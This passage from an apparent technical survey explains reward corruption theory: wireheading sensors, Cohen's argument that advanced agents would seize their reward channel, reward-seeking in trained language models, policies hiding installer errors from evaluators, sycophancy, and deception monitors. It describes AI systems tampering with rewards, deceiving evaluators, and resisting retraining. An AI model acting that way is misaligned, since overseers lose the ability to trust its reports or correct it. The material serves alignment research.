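where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest episode, γ is the discount factor and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a reward is visible one time in 20 instead of every time, the bound is 20 times larger. Kazemipour and colleagues also show that a dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable. The bound ignores rewards whose probability of being seen is exactly zero, because no amount of exploration would reveal them.

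In experiments, the algorithm beat the earlier one by Parisi and colleagues in 43 of 48 test environments and matched it in the other five. In a small grid world where some cells never showed their reward, it learned to avoid those cells, even when monitoring revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The earlier algorithm kept visiting them. However, the hidden reward in those cells was −10, the lowest value in the task, so the pessimistic assumption happened to be right. The algorithm would also have avoided the cells if their reward had been high, and its guarantee would still have held, because the guarantee covers performance in the worst case consistent with the observations. That performance may be far below what the best policy would earn in the actual world.

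### Declining to find out

Exploration gives up some expected reward, so it is sometimes right not to explore. Suppose the desk's manager thinks there is an 80% chance that staff could solve 30% of hard cases and a 20% chance that they could solve 70%. The average is 38%, below the break-even point of 50%, so each hard case the desk accepts loses 0.12 of a solved case in expectation. A trial of 30 cases would almost always show which figure is right, but would lose an expected 3.6 solved cases. If the figure turned out to be 70%, the desk would gain 0.2 of a solved case on each later hard case. There is a 20% chance of that, so the expected gain is 0.04 per later case, and the trial is worthwhile if more than 90 hard cases follow it.

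With only 60 hard cases left, the manager should decline the trial, but declining provides no evidence about hard cases. After rejecting all 60, the manager should still think there is a 20% chance that accepting them would have been better. An outsider who hears that a sensible manager has kept the policy for years also learns little about hard cases, since either a low opinion of them or a high cost of testing them would explain it.

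Whether the trial is worth running also depends on whose future cases count. A manager who leaves after 60 more hard cases has no personal reason to run it, though thousands more may reach the desk after that. With 6,000 to come, the same trial would be worth 240 solved cases to the organisation, against 3.6 lost by running it.

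## Theory of rewards the policy corrupts

A learner in a partial-monitoring game or a monitored decision process may not see every reward, but the rewards it does see are accurate. The persuasive help desk gets a score for every case, but some of the scores are wrong, and its policy determines how many. Everitt and colleagues found that what a learner can achieve under these conditions depends mainly on whether it can check a score using information from elsewhere.

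### A sensor that fails in the shower

Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, together with two functions. The true reward function Ṙ gives each state a reward between 0 and 1, and the corruption function C turns this into the observed reward R̂:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The subscript s means the distortion can differ from state to state. The learner sees its current state and the observed reward there, but not Ṙ or C.

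In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged everywhere else. The robot's policy determines which states it visits, so its average observed reward is accurate if it stays out of the shower and inflated if it goes in. C can also represent a bug in scoring code, a supervisor whom the policy has deceived, or a learner that tampers with its own sensor, which researchers call wireheading.

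### The mirror-image world

If the learner has no information about how true and observed reward are related, every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this case, showing that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest regret any policy could have.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Say the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes in the kitchen. In one world, the shower sensor is broken and the true rewards are 0 and 0.8. In the mirror-image world, each true reward r becomes 1 − r, so the shower is worth 1 and the kitchen 0.2, and the broken sensor is in the kitchen, where it displays 0.2 as 0.8. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share x of its time in the shower and the rest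 in the kitchen, it loses 0.8x per step in the first world and 0.8(1 − x) in the second. These losses add up to 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more.

In general, let M and m be the most and least true reward any policy can earn over t steps in the first world, and let G be the true reward the learner earns there. The learner's regret is M − G. In the mirror world the best policy earns t − m and the learner earns t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets sum to M − m, the regret of the worst policy in the first world, so one of them must be at least half of that.

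In the shower example, a robot that ignores its rewards and tosses a coin loses 0.4 per step in either world, and no method that learns from the rewards can do better in the worst case. A similar proof gives the same result for the hopeless games of partial monitoring, although the learner in those games sees only blanks, while the robot sees numbers whose meaning it does not know.

Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. Most people would think a kitchen sensor very unlikely to run backwards, and they would probably be right, but they know this from experience with sensors and could not have learned it from the rewards.

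### Two corrupt states are enough

If the observed reward were never off by more than some small amount ε, a learner that chose the policy with the highest observed reward would lose at most 2ε of true reward per step. But the error is large in the shower and the boat race, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero or close to it.

Everitt and colleagues instead limit how many states can be corrupt. Designers may have made some states safe, meaning that observed reward is always accurate there. The rest are risky, and at most q of them are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also add three conditions that make the learner's task easier still: the learner can get from any state to any other, it can stay in any state, and high rewards are common. The last condition means that at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2, at least a tenth have one of at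 least 0.9, and so on.

Even then, with n risky states and only two of them corrupt, a learner that maximises observed reward can have a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n. Suppose a robot explores a house with ten rooms, observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and settles in the room that reads 1.0. In one world that fits these readings, only two sensors are wrong: the room that reads 1.0 is truly worth 0.1, and the room that reads 0.1 is truly worth 1.0. The robot then loses 0.9 per step forever. If it had picked a room at random and stayed there, it would have lost 0.45 per step on average.

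Everitt and colleagues also consider a Bayesian learner that uses the sensor reading only as evidence about the true reward. It assigns a probability to every possible world, updates these probabilities with each observation, and chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward. They prove that this learner can have the same regret of 1 − 1/n.

Suppose the robot gives probability p to the world in which the top and bottom rooms are swapped, and 1 − p to the world in which all sensors work. The top room, which reads 1.0, has an expected true reward of 1 − 0.9p. The room that reads 0.9 is worth 0.9 in both worlds, so the robot prefers the top room as long as p is below 1/9. No number of visits to the rooms changes p, because the two worlds produce identical readings. If p starts at 0.05, it stays there, and the robot remains in the top room even in the swapped world.

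A more suspicious robot, with p above 1/9, would move to the room that reads 0.9 and lose at most 0.1 in either of these worlds. But in a third world with the same readings, the room that reads 0.9 is truly worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 is truly worth 1.0, so the suspicious robot loses 0.9 per step. Whichever reading a learner ends up trusting most, that reading is wrong in some world with two corrupt states. The proof requires only that the learner's beliefs come to favour one state over all the others, which happens for almost all starting beliefs.

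This result concerns the worst world in the class. The Bayesian learner still does as well as any learner could on average across the worlds it considers possible, weighted by its own probabilities. If engineers have tested the sensors and set p from the results, the robot may do very well. The information that protects it then comes from the tests, not from its own reward record.

### Reward as evidence

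Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe another learner that does no better than an ordinary one, even though it is designed to learn the true value of each state. It treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function that gives those values. Unlike the Bayesian robot, it assumes that every reward it observes is accurate.

Suppose a chess program assigns equal probability to a certain final position being a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth 0. Reaching the position by normal play then has an expected value of 0.5. The program could also alter its sensor to read 1 in every position. It predicts that it would then see a 1 and conclude that the position was a win, so it values tampering at 1. In general, after seeing reward r in some state, the program keeps only the utility functions that give this state the value r. The expected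 utility is therefore r, and the program chooses the same actions as one that maximises the reading.

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to let the program take an action only if its forecast of the sensor's reading matches its forecast of the true utility. For normal play, both forecasts give a 50% chance of a 1. For tampering, the sensor forecast rises to 100% while the utility forecast stays at 50%, so the program may not tamper. They prove that under this rule the program values actions by the states they lead to and no longer gains anything from a high reading in itself. It can still learn from the readings.

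The method is demanding for the designer, who must supply beliefs about utility that match the sensor forecast whenever the sensor works. How to do this robustly was left open. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. In addition, the program learns reliably only if its readings are accurate whenever it isn't deliberately tampering with them. The shower robot doesn't meet this condition because its sensor fails by accident.

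### Feedback from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the reward for standing in the shower only by standing there, where its sensor does not work. If a state's observed reward is too high, the learner therefore never gets evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues change this with decoupled feedback, where the learner in each state s receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state s′ that may differ from s. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot the reward for standing in the shower. Whether a report is corrupt depends on the state in which the learner receives it, not on the state it describes.

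The paper illustrates the difference with two states whose true rewards can each be 0 or 1. The learner knows that at most one state is corrupt. In the table, (0, 1) means state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1.

| Feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
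| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the true rewards could be (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, (1, 1) if state 1 is corrupt, or (0, 1) if neither is. Only (1, 0) is ruled out, because it would require both states to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the learner observes rewards for both states from each state. The true rewards must then be (0, 1), because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt.

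The ordinary learner can still choose correctly here, because state 2 is at least as good as state 1 in all three remaining cases. If both states could be corrupt, (1, 0) would also be possible, and state 2 could be the worst choice. With more than two states, as in the ten-room house, the learner can choose wrongly even if at most two states are corrupt.

The general theorem gives two ways to learn the true reward of a state. The learner can receive a report on it in a state known to be safe, or it can receive reports in more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states, and take a majority vote. If q is 2, reports from five states are enough, because at most two are wrong and at least three give the true reward. If one of these conditions holds for every state, the learner can find the whole true reward function in finite expected time. The average regret of the Bayesian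 learner that failed in the ten-room house then tends to zero.

More than 2q reports on a state guarantee an answer, whatever the reports are. Fewer can be enough if they match. In the two-state example, q is 1 and each state has only two reports, but the two match and at most one can be wrong, so both must be right.

Finite time may still be very long. The proof uses a learner that acts at random, and its bound is 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and D is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the best route. With ten states, four actions and a D of 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps. A sensible learner would need far fewer, but the theorem establishes only that the true reward is identified, not that it is learned quickly.

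Everitt and colleagues compare several sources of feedback by these conditions. Ordinary rewards provide one report per state, so they meet the conditions only if the state is safe or no state is corrupt. Stories about good and bad behaviour can reach the learner in many states and can describe almost any state. A supervisor can evaluate carefully while the learner is back in a laboratory where the equipment is known to work. Everitt and colleagues consider both stories and laboratory evaluations realistic ways to meet the conditions when the problem is a faulty sensor.

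Observing a supervisor's actions is a borderline case, because those actions mostly give information about nearby states. In the paper's example, whenever a robot in state 2 lets a human influence the next move, it sees the human try to stay there, yet half the time they end up in state 1. Either the human wants to stay and often fails, or the human wants to leave, succeeds half the time, and the robot misperceives the human's actions. No observation in state 1 can show which explanation is correct. If the robot considers misperception less likely, it will stay in state 2, and if it is wrong, its regret is as high as possible.

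The technician who inspects a random sample of the help desk's closed cases provides the first kind of feedback, from a safe state, as long as the staff cannot influence the inspection. Three reviewers would also suffice if at most one of them could be wrong about any case. But if the staff's explanations mislead all the reviewers in the same way, they will agree on the wrong score. The mirror-image argument also applies to decoupled feedback. Without a safe state or a limit on corruption, a learner cannot tell whether its reports are all correct or all wrong in a consistent way.

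### Choosing at random among good-looking options

When no second source of feedback is available, the learner can reduce the damage by optimising less hard. A quantiliser does this by visiting every state, listing those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, picking one at random and staying there. Everitt and colleagues took the idea from a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor.

In the ten-room house with the top and bottom rooms swapped, a quantiliser with a threshold of 0.55 chooses among the five rooms that read 0.6 to 1.0. Their true rewards are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.62. The expected regret is 0.38, compared with 0.9 for a robot that always takes the room with the highest reading.

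The general bound follows from a simple count. If high rewards are as common as in the easy environments above, at least (1 − δ)|S| states pass the threshold, and at most q of them are corrupt. The chance of picking an accurate one is therefore at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|), and its true reward is at least δ. A higher threshold raises the reward from an accurate state but leaves fewer accurate states among which to hide the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits average regret to

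1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

For two corrupt states and no safe ones, the bound compares with the worst case for a maximiser as follows:

| Number of states | Maximiser's regret in the worst case | Upper bound on quantiliser's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.09 |

Randomising helps because a maximiser chooses the states where errors inflate the observed reward most. If corrupt states were distributed independently of the learner's preferences, randomising would not help.

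The result also depends on whether the learner randomises over actions or states. Suppose one button leads to an honest state with a reward of 0.9, and 99 other buttons lead to a corrupt state that displays 1 but is truly worth 0. Many learning programs usually press the button with the highest estimated reward and occasionally press one at random, so they nearly always reach the corrupt state. A quantiliser that chooses at random between the two states gets the honest one half the time, for an average regret of 0.45.

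In most real tasks, a learner cannot stay in one good state and keep collecting its reward, so it has to choose among policies. Many high-scoring policies may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general quantiliser that picks among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. The quantiliser must first estimate the value of every policy, so they offer it only as a theoretical device. Its guarantee also becomes weak when the learner spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states.

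Whether quantilisation works in practice depends on how common corruption is among the options that look good. In the boat race, going round in circles scored only about 20% more than winning. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect that a quantiliser that accepts a 20% lower score could choose from a large range of winning policies. Suppose the help desk tries 1,000 reply scripts and picks at random from the 45 with the highest scores. If only two scripts persuade customers that unsolved problems are solved, the chance of picking one is at most about 4%. But persuasion may be an easy way to get a high score, and if 40 of the 45 scripts rely on it, the chance is 89%.

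### How strong the assumptions are

Both results assume an easy environment in which, for example, the agent can stay in any state, which is rarely possible outside toy problems. These assumptions strengthen the theorem about two corrupt states, since learners fail even with an unrealistic advantage, but they limit where the bound for the simple quantiliser applies.

| Assumption | Where it is needed | When it is plausible |
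|---|---|---|
| At most q states are corrupt | Majority voting and quantilisation | Isolated sensor faults, but not a trick that works everywhere or an error that all judges share |
| Some states are known to be safe | The other route to learning true reward from decoupled feedback | Audits or laboratory tests that the policy cannot affect |
| High true rewards are common and the learner can stay in any state | The simple quantiliser's bound | Many tasks offer numerous ways to do well, but few let the learner stay in one place |
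| The learner knows which state it is in, and each state's corruption is fixed | All the results | Faults confined to the reward sensor that do not spread or get worse |

The last assumption excludes some of the most worrying cases. Suppose the shower permanently damages the robot's sensor, so that it reads 1 in every room. We can describe this by counting each room twice, once with a working sensor and once with a broken one. The ten-room house then has 20 states, ten of them corrupt. A majority vote would need reports from more than 20 states, but only 20 exist. The robot could recover only by going somewhere that is safe even for a robot with a damaged sensor, such as a workshop that repairs it.

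Everitt and colleagues list this kind of lasting tampering as an open problem, along with hidden states and environments too large to explore completely.

### The signal and what it stands for

In all these theorems, the learner knows that its rewards are reports about something else, but some of the reports may be false. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an advanced artificial agent that has to work out what its rewards are about. Suppose its operators send it a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may conclude that it should bring about whatever satisfied them, or that it should make the reward itself arrive. Both hypotheses fit every past reward, as long as nobody has interfered with the signal.

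The agent could test whether its goal is the operators' satisfaction or the signal itself by interfering with the signal. But the result can only support the second hypothesis, because if the agent makes the channel deliver a high reward while the operators are dissatisfied, it still observes a high reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that the goal is the signal, and that the agent therefore has an incentive to take control of the channel.

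An agent that thinks the signal hypothesis is improbable may still find it worth testing. Suppose the agent gives it a probability of 1%. Honest work earns 0.6 per step under either hypothesis, while interfering earns 1 per step if the signal is what counts and 0 if it is not. A one-step test has a 99% chance of losing 0.6, an expected loss of 0.594, and a 1% chance of gaining 0.4 on every step from then on, an expected gain of 0.004 per step. The test is therefore worth running only if the agent plans more than about 150 steps ahead. The value of the help-desk manager's trial of hard cases depended on the number of future cases in the same way.

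The full argument has six assumptions, which Michael Cohen defends in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as humans at forming hypotheses about how its environment works, including where its rewards come from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the signal hypothesis.
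4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to experiment with its reward channel. The last two concern whether humans could stop the agent from taking over the channel and protecting it from interference. On this basis, Cohen argues that a sufficiently capable long-term planner would end up killing everyone. That conclusion depends heavily on how much power such an agent could gain, but the point about ambiguous rewards does not.

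Several designs would violate one of the assumptions. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead has little to gain from a test, as in the calculation above. A program that has only ever seen chessboards would probably favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess, because a hypothesis about memory cells in a computer takes much more information to specify. A quantiliser might not run the test even when it has the highest expected reward. Cohen accepts these exceptions but expects developers to want agents that plan far ahead, know about the real world and perform better than a quantiliser could. The essay's probabilities for each assumption are Cohen's personal estimates.

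Cohen and colleagues also question whether richer feedback would help. Suppose people tell the agent how good the world would be after sequences of actions it has not taken. They can judge only from the descriptions they are given, so they may give a high score to a plan whose harmful part they do not notice. An agent trained on these scores learns to predict what people would say. This does not contradict the theorem on decoupled feedback, which assumes that reports from safe states equal the true reward and that the learner knows this. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that does not know this and cannot learn it from the reports.

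### Does training by reward produce an agent that seeks reward?

Critics have replied that an agent trained with rewards need not seek reward. In the most common training methods, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's internal parameters, so that actions that came before a high reward become more likely in similar situations. If people reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the adjustments strengthen whatever internal processes got the rubbish into the bin. These processes may recognise rubbish and move an arm without representing the reward.

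Suppose the robot later learns that pressing a button delivers reward, but training has never reinforced pressing it. A robot that cares about rubbish might even avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and turn the robot away from its work. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the learner tries every action, including those it has reason to avoid.

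The critics also say that the ambiguity of past rewards counts against Cohen's argument. If rubbish went into the bin every time the robot was rewarded, training selected for putting rubbish in bins just as strongly as for getting reward. The record therefore gives no reason to expect that reward became the goal.

Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each new game and then do that. Cohen argues that an agent that performs well across many kinds of task must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately, and that once it found this worked, it would consider doing so elsewhere. Critics had pointed out that people learn partly from rewards in the brain, yet most do not devote their lives to maximising them. Cohen replies that people also have innate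 drives, which an agent trained only by reward would lack.

The video-game example convincingly shows what a capable agent must be able to do, but it does not establish that the agent would pursue reward when other goals had also worked. The rubbish robot example shows that training can produce a different goal, but not how often this happens. A robot that wanted to keep collecting rubbish might still try to control the reward button to prevent people from retraining it.

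The rubbish robot also starts training without any concept of reward, whereas a language model has usually read a great deal about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore strengthen its reasoning about them from the start. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far such training makes a model follow its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The difference in style between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

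They applied this test to successive versions of a model from an OpenAI reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the difference stayed small throughout. This is evidence that reward training can make a model increasingly sensitive to what it believes is rewarded, which we would not expect from the rubbish-robot story. However, the evidence comes from a single training run, and the test cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else. Following a grader's preferences is also a much smaller step than seizing control of the reward channel.

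A model may be motivated by something other than reward or the intended goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least about as plausible as a desire for reward, and carry different risks. A model that wants high scores and one that wants developers to keep using it could behave identically throughout training and earn the same rewards as a model that simply wants to do the task well.

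Further testing does not necessarily separate these models, because a model may believe that a test is graded too. In two honesty tests, Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of the OpenAI model was much more honest when the invented documents had described graders as rewarding honesty than when they had described graders as rewarding task completion. An early version's honesty changed far less. A high honesty score from the late version is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it believed that nobody was grading it.

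## Theory of rewards given by a judge the policy can influence

A reward can be wrong even when every sensor works and nobody has tampered with the scoring code. If the reward is a person's judgment, it depends on what that person believes, and the policy may have shaped those beliefs. If a program is still learning which reward function to maximise, its own actions may influence what it learns.

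### Rewarding what the evaluator believes

Chatbot developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and further training makes the policy score highly on that function. Earlier analyses assumed that the evaluators see everything the policy does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop this assumption. In their model, the evaluator sees only some observations o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about the full course of events s. If G(s) is the true value of those events, the evaluator judges the observations by their average value under that belief:

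G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

The evaluator tends to prefer whichever observations look better, and does so more reliably when the gap is large. With unlimited comparisons, training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs. We can call that average the policy's apparent value. It differs from the true value in two ways:

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

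If the best-looking policy is truly worse than the best one, it must make up the difference by causing more overestimation or less underestimation. Lang and colleagues define a failure for each case, using the truly best policy as the reference:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy causes more overestimation than the reference policy and looks better than it.
- Overjustification: the policy causes less underestimation than the reference policy and is truly worse than it.

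They prove that at least one of the two occurs whenever training picks a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one that looks worse. They assume that the same events always produce the same observations.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning, but instead uses the whole hour to prove how much work they did.

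### An installer that hides its errors

In the paper's main example, a program has to install graphics drivers and then, if it is worth the risk, a second package called CUDA. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The program can also run the installation with error messages switched off, so that a failure leaves no trace. The evaluator would subtract a further r for a hidden failure.

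A log that mentions the drivers but not CUDA has two possible explanations. Either the program stopped after the drivers, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time and r is 1, the three policies compare as follows:

| After the drivers | True value | Apparent value, h = 0.5 | Apparent value, h = 0.9 |
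|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

When h is 0.5, the policy that hides errors looks best, although it is actually worse than honest logging. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5. When h is 0.9, the honest policy looks best.

The switch happens where a visible failure and a silent log look equally bad. A visible failure lowers the apparent value by 5, and a silent log lowers it by h(5 + r), so hiding errors looks better whenever

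h < 5/(5 + r)

When r = 1, honesty scores higher only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. This threshold falls to 50% when r = 5, and it does not depend on the chance of success. Lang and colleagues also trained small programs on the choices of a simulated evaluator, and the programs switched exactly where the formula predicts.

Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, which has a true value of 1, compared with −2.5 for trying and logging the result. But an evaluator with h = 0.9 reads the silent log as a probable cover-up and gives stopping an apparent value of −4.4. The program therefore overjustifies by attempting an installation that will probably fail, only to show that it isn't hiding anything. With a trusting evaluator (h = 0.5),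 the program hides errors instead. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is best but no value of h makes it look best, because stopping always leaves a silent log, while the error-hiding policy leaves one only when it fails and otherwise shows a success.

### What knowing the policy or the evaluator can fix

The apparent value equals the true value if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about its consequences. For example, an evaluator who knew that the installer always hid errors would treat every silent log as a failure. The policy keeps changing during training, but Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that evaluators can still form calibrated beliefs if they know the initial policy, its update rule and how the environment works. Hidden information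 then makes them less certain but does not systematically mislead them.

Emmons and colleagues also show that a missing error message does not prove that the policy works against the evaluator. They study an assistant that has the same goals as the person but must learn what they are, and find three reasons why it might withhold information. It may choose what to show so as to convey something only it knows. It may learn the person's preferences by seeing how they choose without the information. Or it may withhold information that would make a decision harder for an error-prone person. The second reason no longer applies if the person can tell the assistant what they want.

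Designers can also model the evaluator's beliefs. In an early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designers know about this mistake, they can treat the positive feedback as praise for grasping.

Even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, we may be unable to identify the true objective. The evaluator's choices reveal the average value of each set of observations, up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best. If we can change the rewards so that some courses of events become more valuable and others less, while every average stays the same, we cannot use any amount of feedback to distinguish the old rewards from the new ones. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback identifies the value of every course of events, up to a constant, exactly when no such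 change is possible.

The installer fails this test. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were on. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, their choices show only that the average value of success is 10. Those choices are consistent with valuing both kinds of success at 10, but also with valuing a success at 20 with messages off and 0 with messages on. A learner that settles on the second interpretation will hide errors. In one simulation, a learner with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs did this.

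In a similar example, the program installs Python and then the package NumPy, and a successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message. A silent log can therefore mean that NumPy was installed or that the program never tried. Here, however, the value of not trying can be worked out from other logs that have only one explanation. Subtracting it from the average gives the value of a quiet success, so the objective is identified. In the simulations, a learner with a correct belief model chose the quiet installation, which was the best policy, while ordinary training never did. When the installation had a 50% chance of success, ordinary training led the program to skip NumPy if the evaluator gave more than a 30% probability to a silent log meaning success. Below 30%, the program produced a long log that the evaluator did not want to read.

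People do not have explicit probabilities for every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace them with beliefs about features, such as how correct a proof is. The evaluator's feedback identifies the objective if their beliefs about the available observations vary enough to separate all the feature combinations that can occur. Designers can use a broader model instead of an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, provided it can represent every objective and feedback pattern that the true belief model allows and still leaves no ambiguity about the objective. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tested this.

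None of this covers an evaluator who sees everything relevant but wrongly predicts what will happen next. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and proposes collecting feedback after simulating the later consequences of the policy's advice.

### Evaluators with a bias or a blind spot

The evaluator may also like some answers too much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse raters who favour answers that agree with the user. Training makes agreement more common if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average learned reward than its other answers. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and its agreeing answers all score 0.1 more than the others. The standard method multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.1/β), where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. The model then agrees 73%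 of the time with β = 0.1 and 88% of the time with β = 0.05. A slight preference among raters can therefore make the model agree much more often. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because the model was too agreeable. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) claims more broadly that some distortion is unavoidable whenever the evaluation covers fewer aspects of quality than the true objective. It builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who proved that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. Employers often cannot tell in advance which tasks will suffer, but developers can inspect their reward model, and the paper uses this to predict which qualities the AI system will neglect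 and how badly compared with the others.

### Adding a monitor

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the result of Lang and colleagues as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluation error it adds is at least as large as the true value it loses. The installer with h = 0.5 loses 0.5 of true value by hiding errors and adds 1.5 of evaluation error.

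They add a second program, the monitor, which reads the full record and reports any deception. A verifier checks each report. The monitor earns c for correctly exposing deception and 0 for correctly finding none, and it loses c for any other report. They subtract λ times the monitor's score from the agent's reward. If the verifier is perfect and some truly optimal policy is honest, a large enough penalty makes every equilibrium honest. The expected penalty for each deceptive policy must exceed the evaluation error that policy adds relative to the honest optimal policy. In the installer example, half of all attempts end in a hidden failure, so a penalty λc above 3 is enough.

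The guarantee can still hold with an imperfect verifier. If a correct report should always beat an incorrect one by at least c, the monitor still prefers the correct report when the verifier's average error on any report is below c/2. The condition on the penalty also becomes stricter. The error limit must hold for every record the agent could produce, including ones that would fool the verifier. The verifier must be beyond the policy's influence, like the safe states that make decoupled feedback work.

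### Choosing which parent to ask

Some programs act on their reward function while they are still learning it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is easier in banking than in medicine, so the child would get a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function but only 1 under the doctor's.

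They call a learning process riggable if the learner's policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with, and unriggable if it cannot. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the learner's actions can do no more than provide evidence about those facts. The same child can be in any of three positions, depending on what the parents would say:

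| The parents' answers | Type of learning | What the choice of parent does |
|---|---|---|
| Both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Leaves the odds at 50%, but settles the career if the parents would disagree |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

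In the riggable case, the child may choose an option that is worse by every reward function it might adopt. Suppose both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions subtract 1 for asking the mother. The banker's function gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, and the doctor's gives 0 and 1, so asking the father is better by both. But the child judges each option by the reward function that the option would lead it to adopt. It therefore compares 9 as a future banker with 1 as a future doctor, and asks the mother.

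Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy in an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way. The best policy in a riggable process may also avoid this with the actual reward functions, but there is always some way to replace those functions that would make the best policy give up reward.

Riggable learners can also avoid learning. In a small simulated grid, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the learner can walk to a parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. If it can predict with certainty that both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them. It stays undecided between the two careers and takes the money, for an expected reward of 4.9. Under the reward function for the doctor career, taking the money earns −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

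An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program earns a point if it wins. Before the toss, it can choose to earn the point when its opponent wins instead. Whichever it chooses, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program chooses to be rewarded when its opponent wins.

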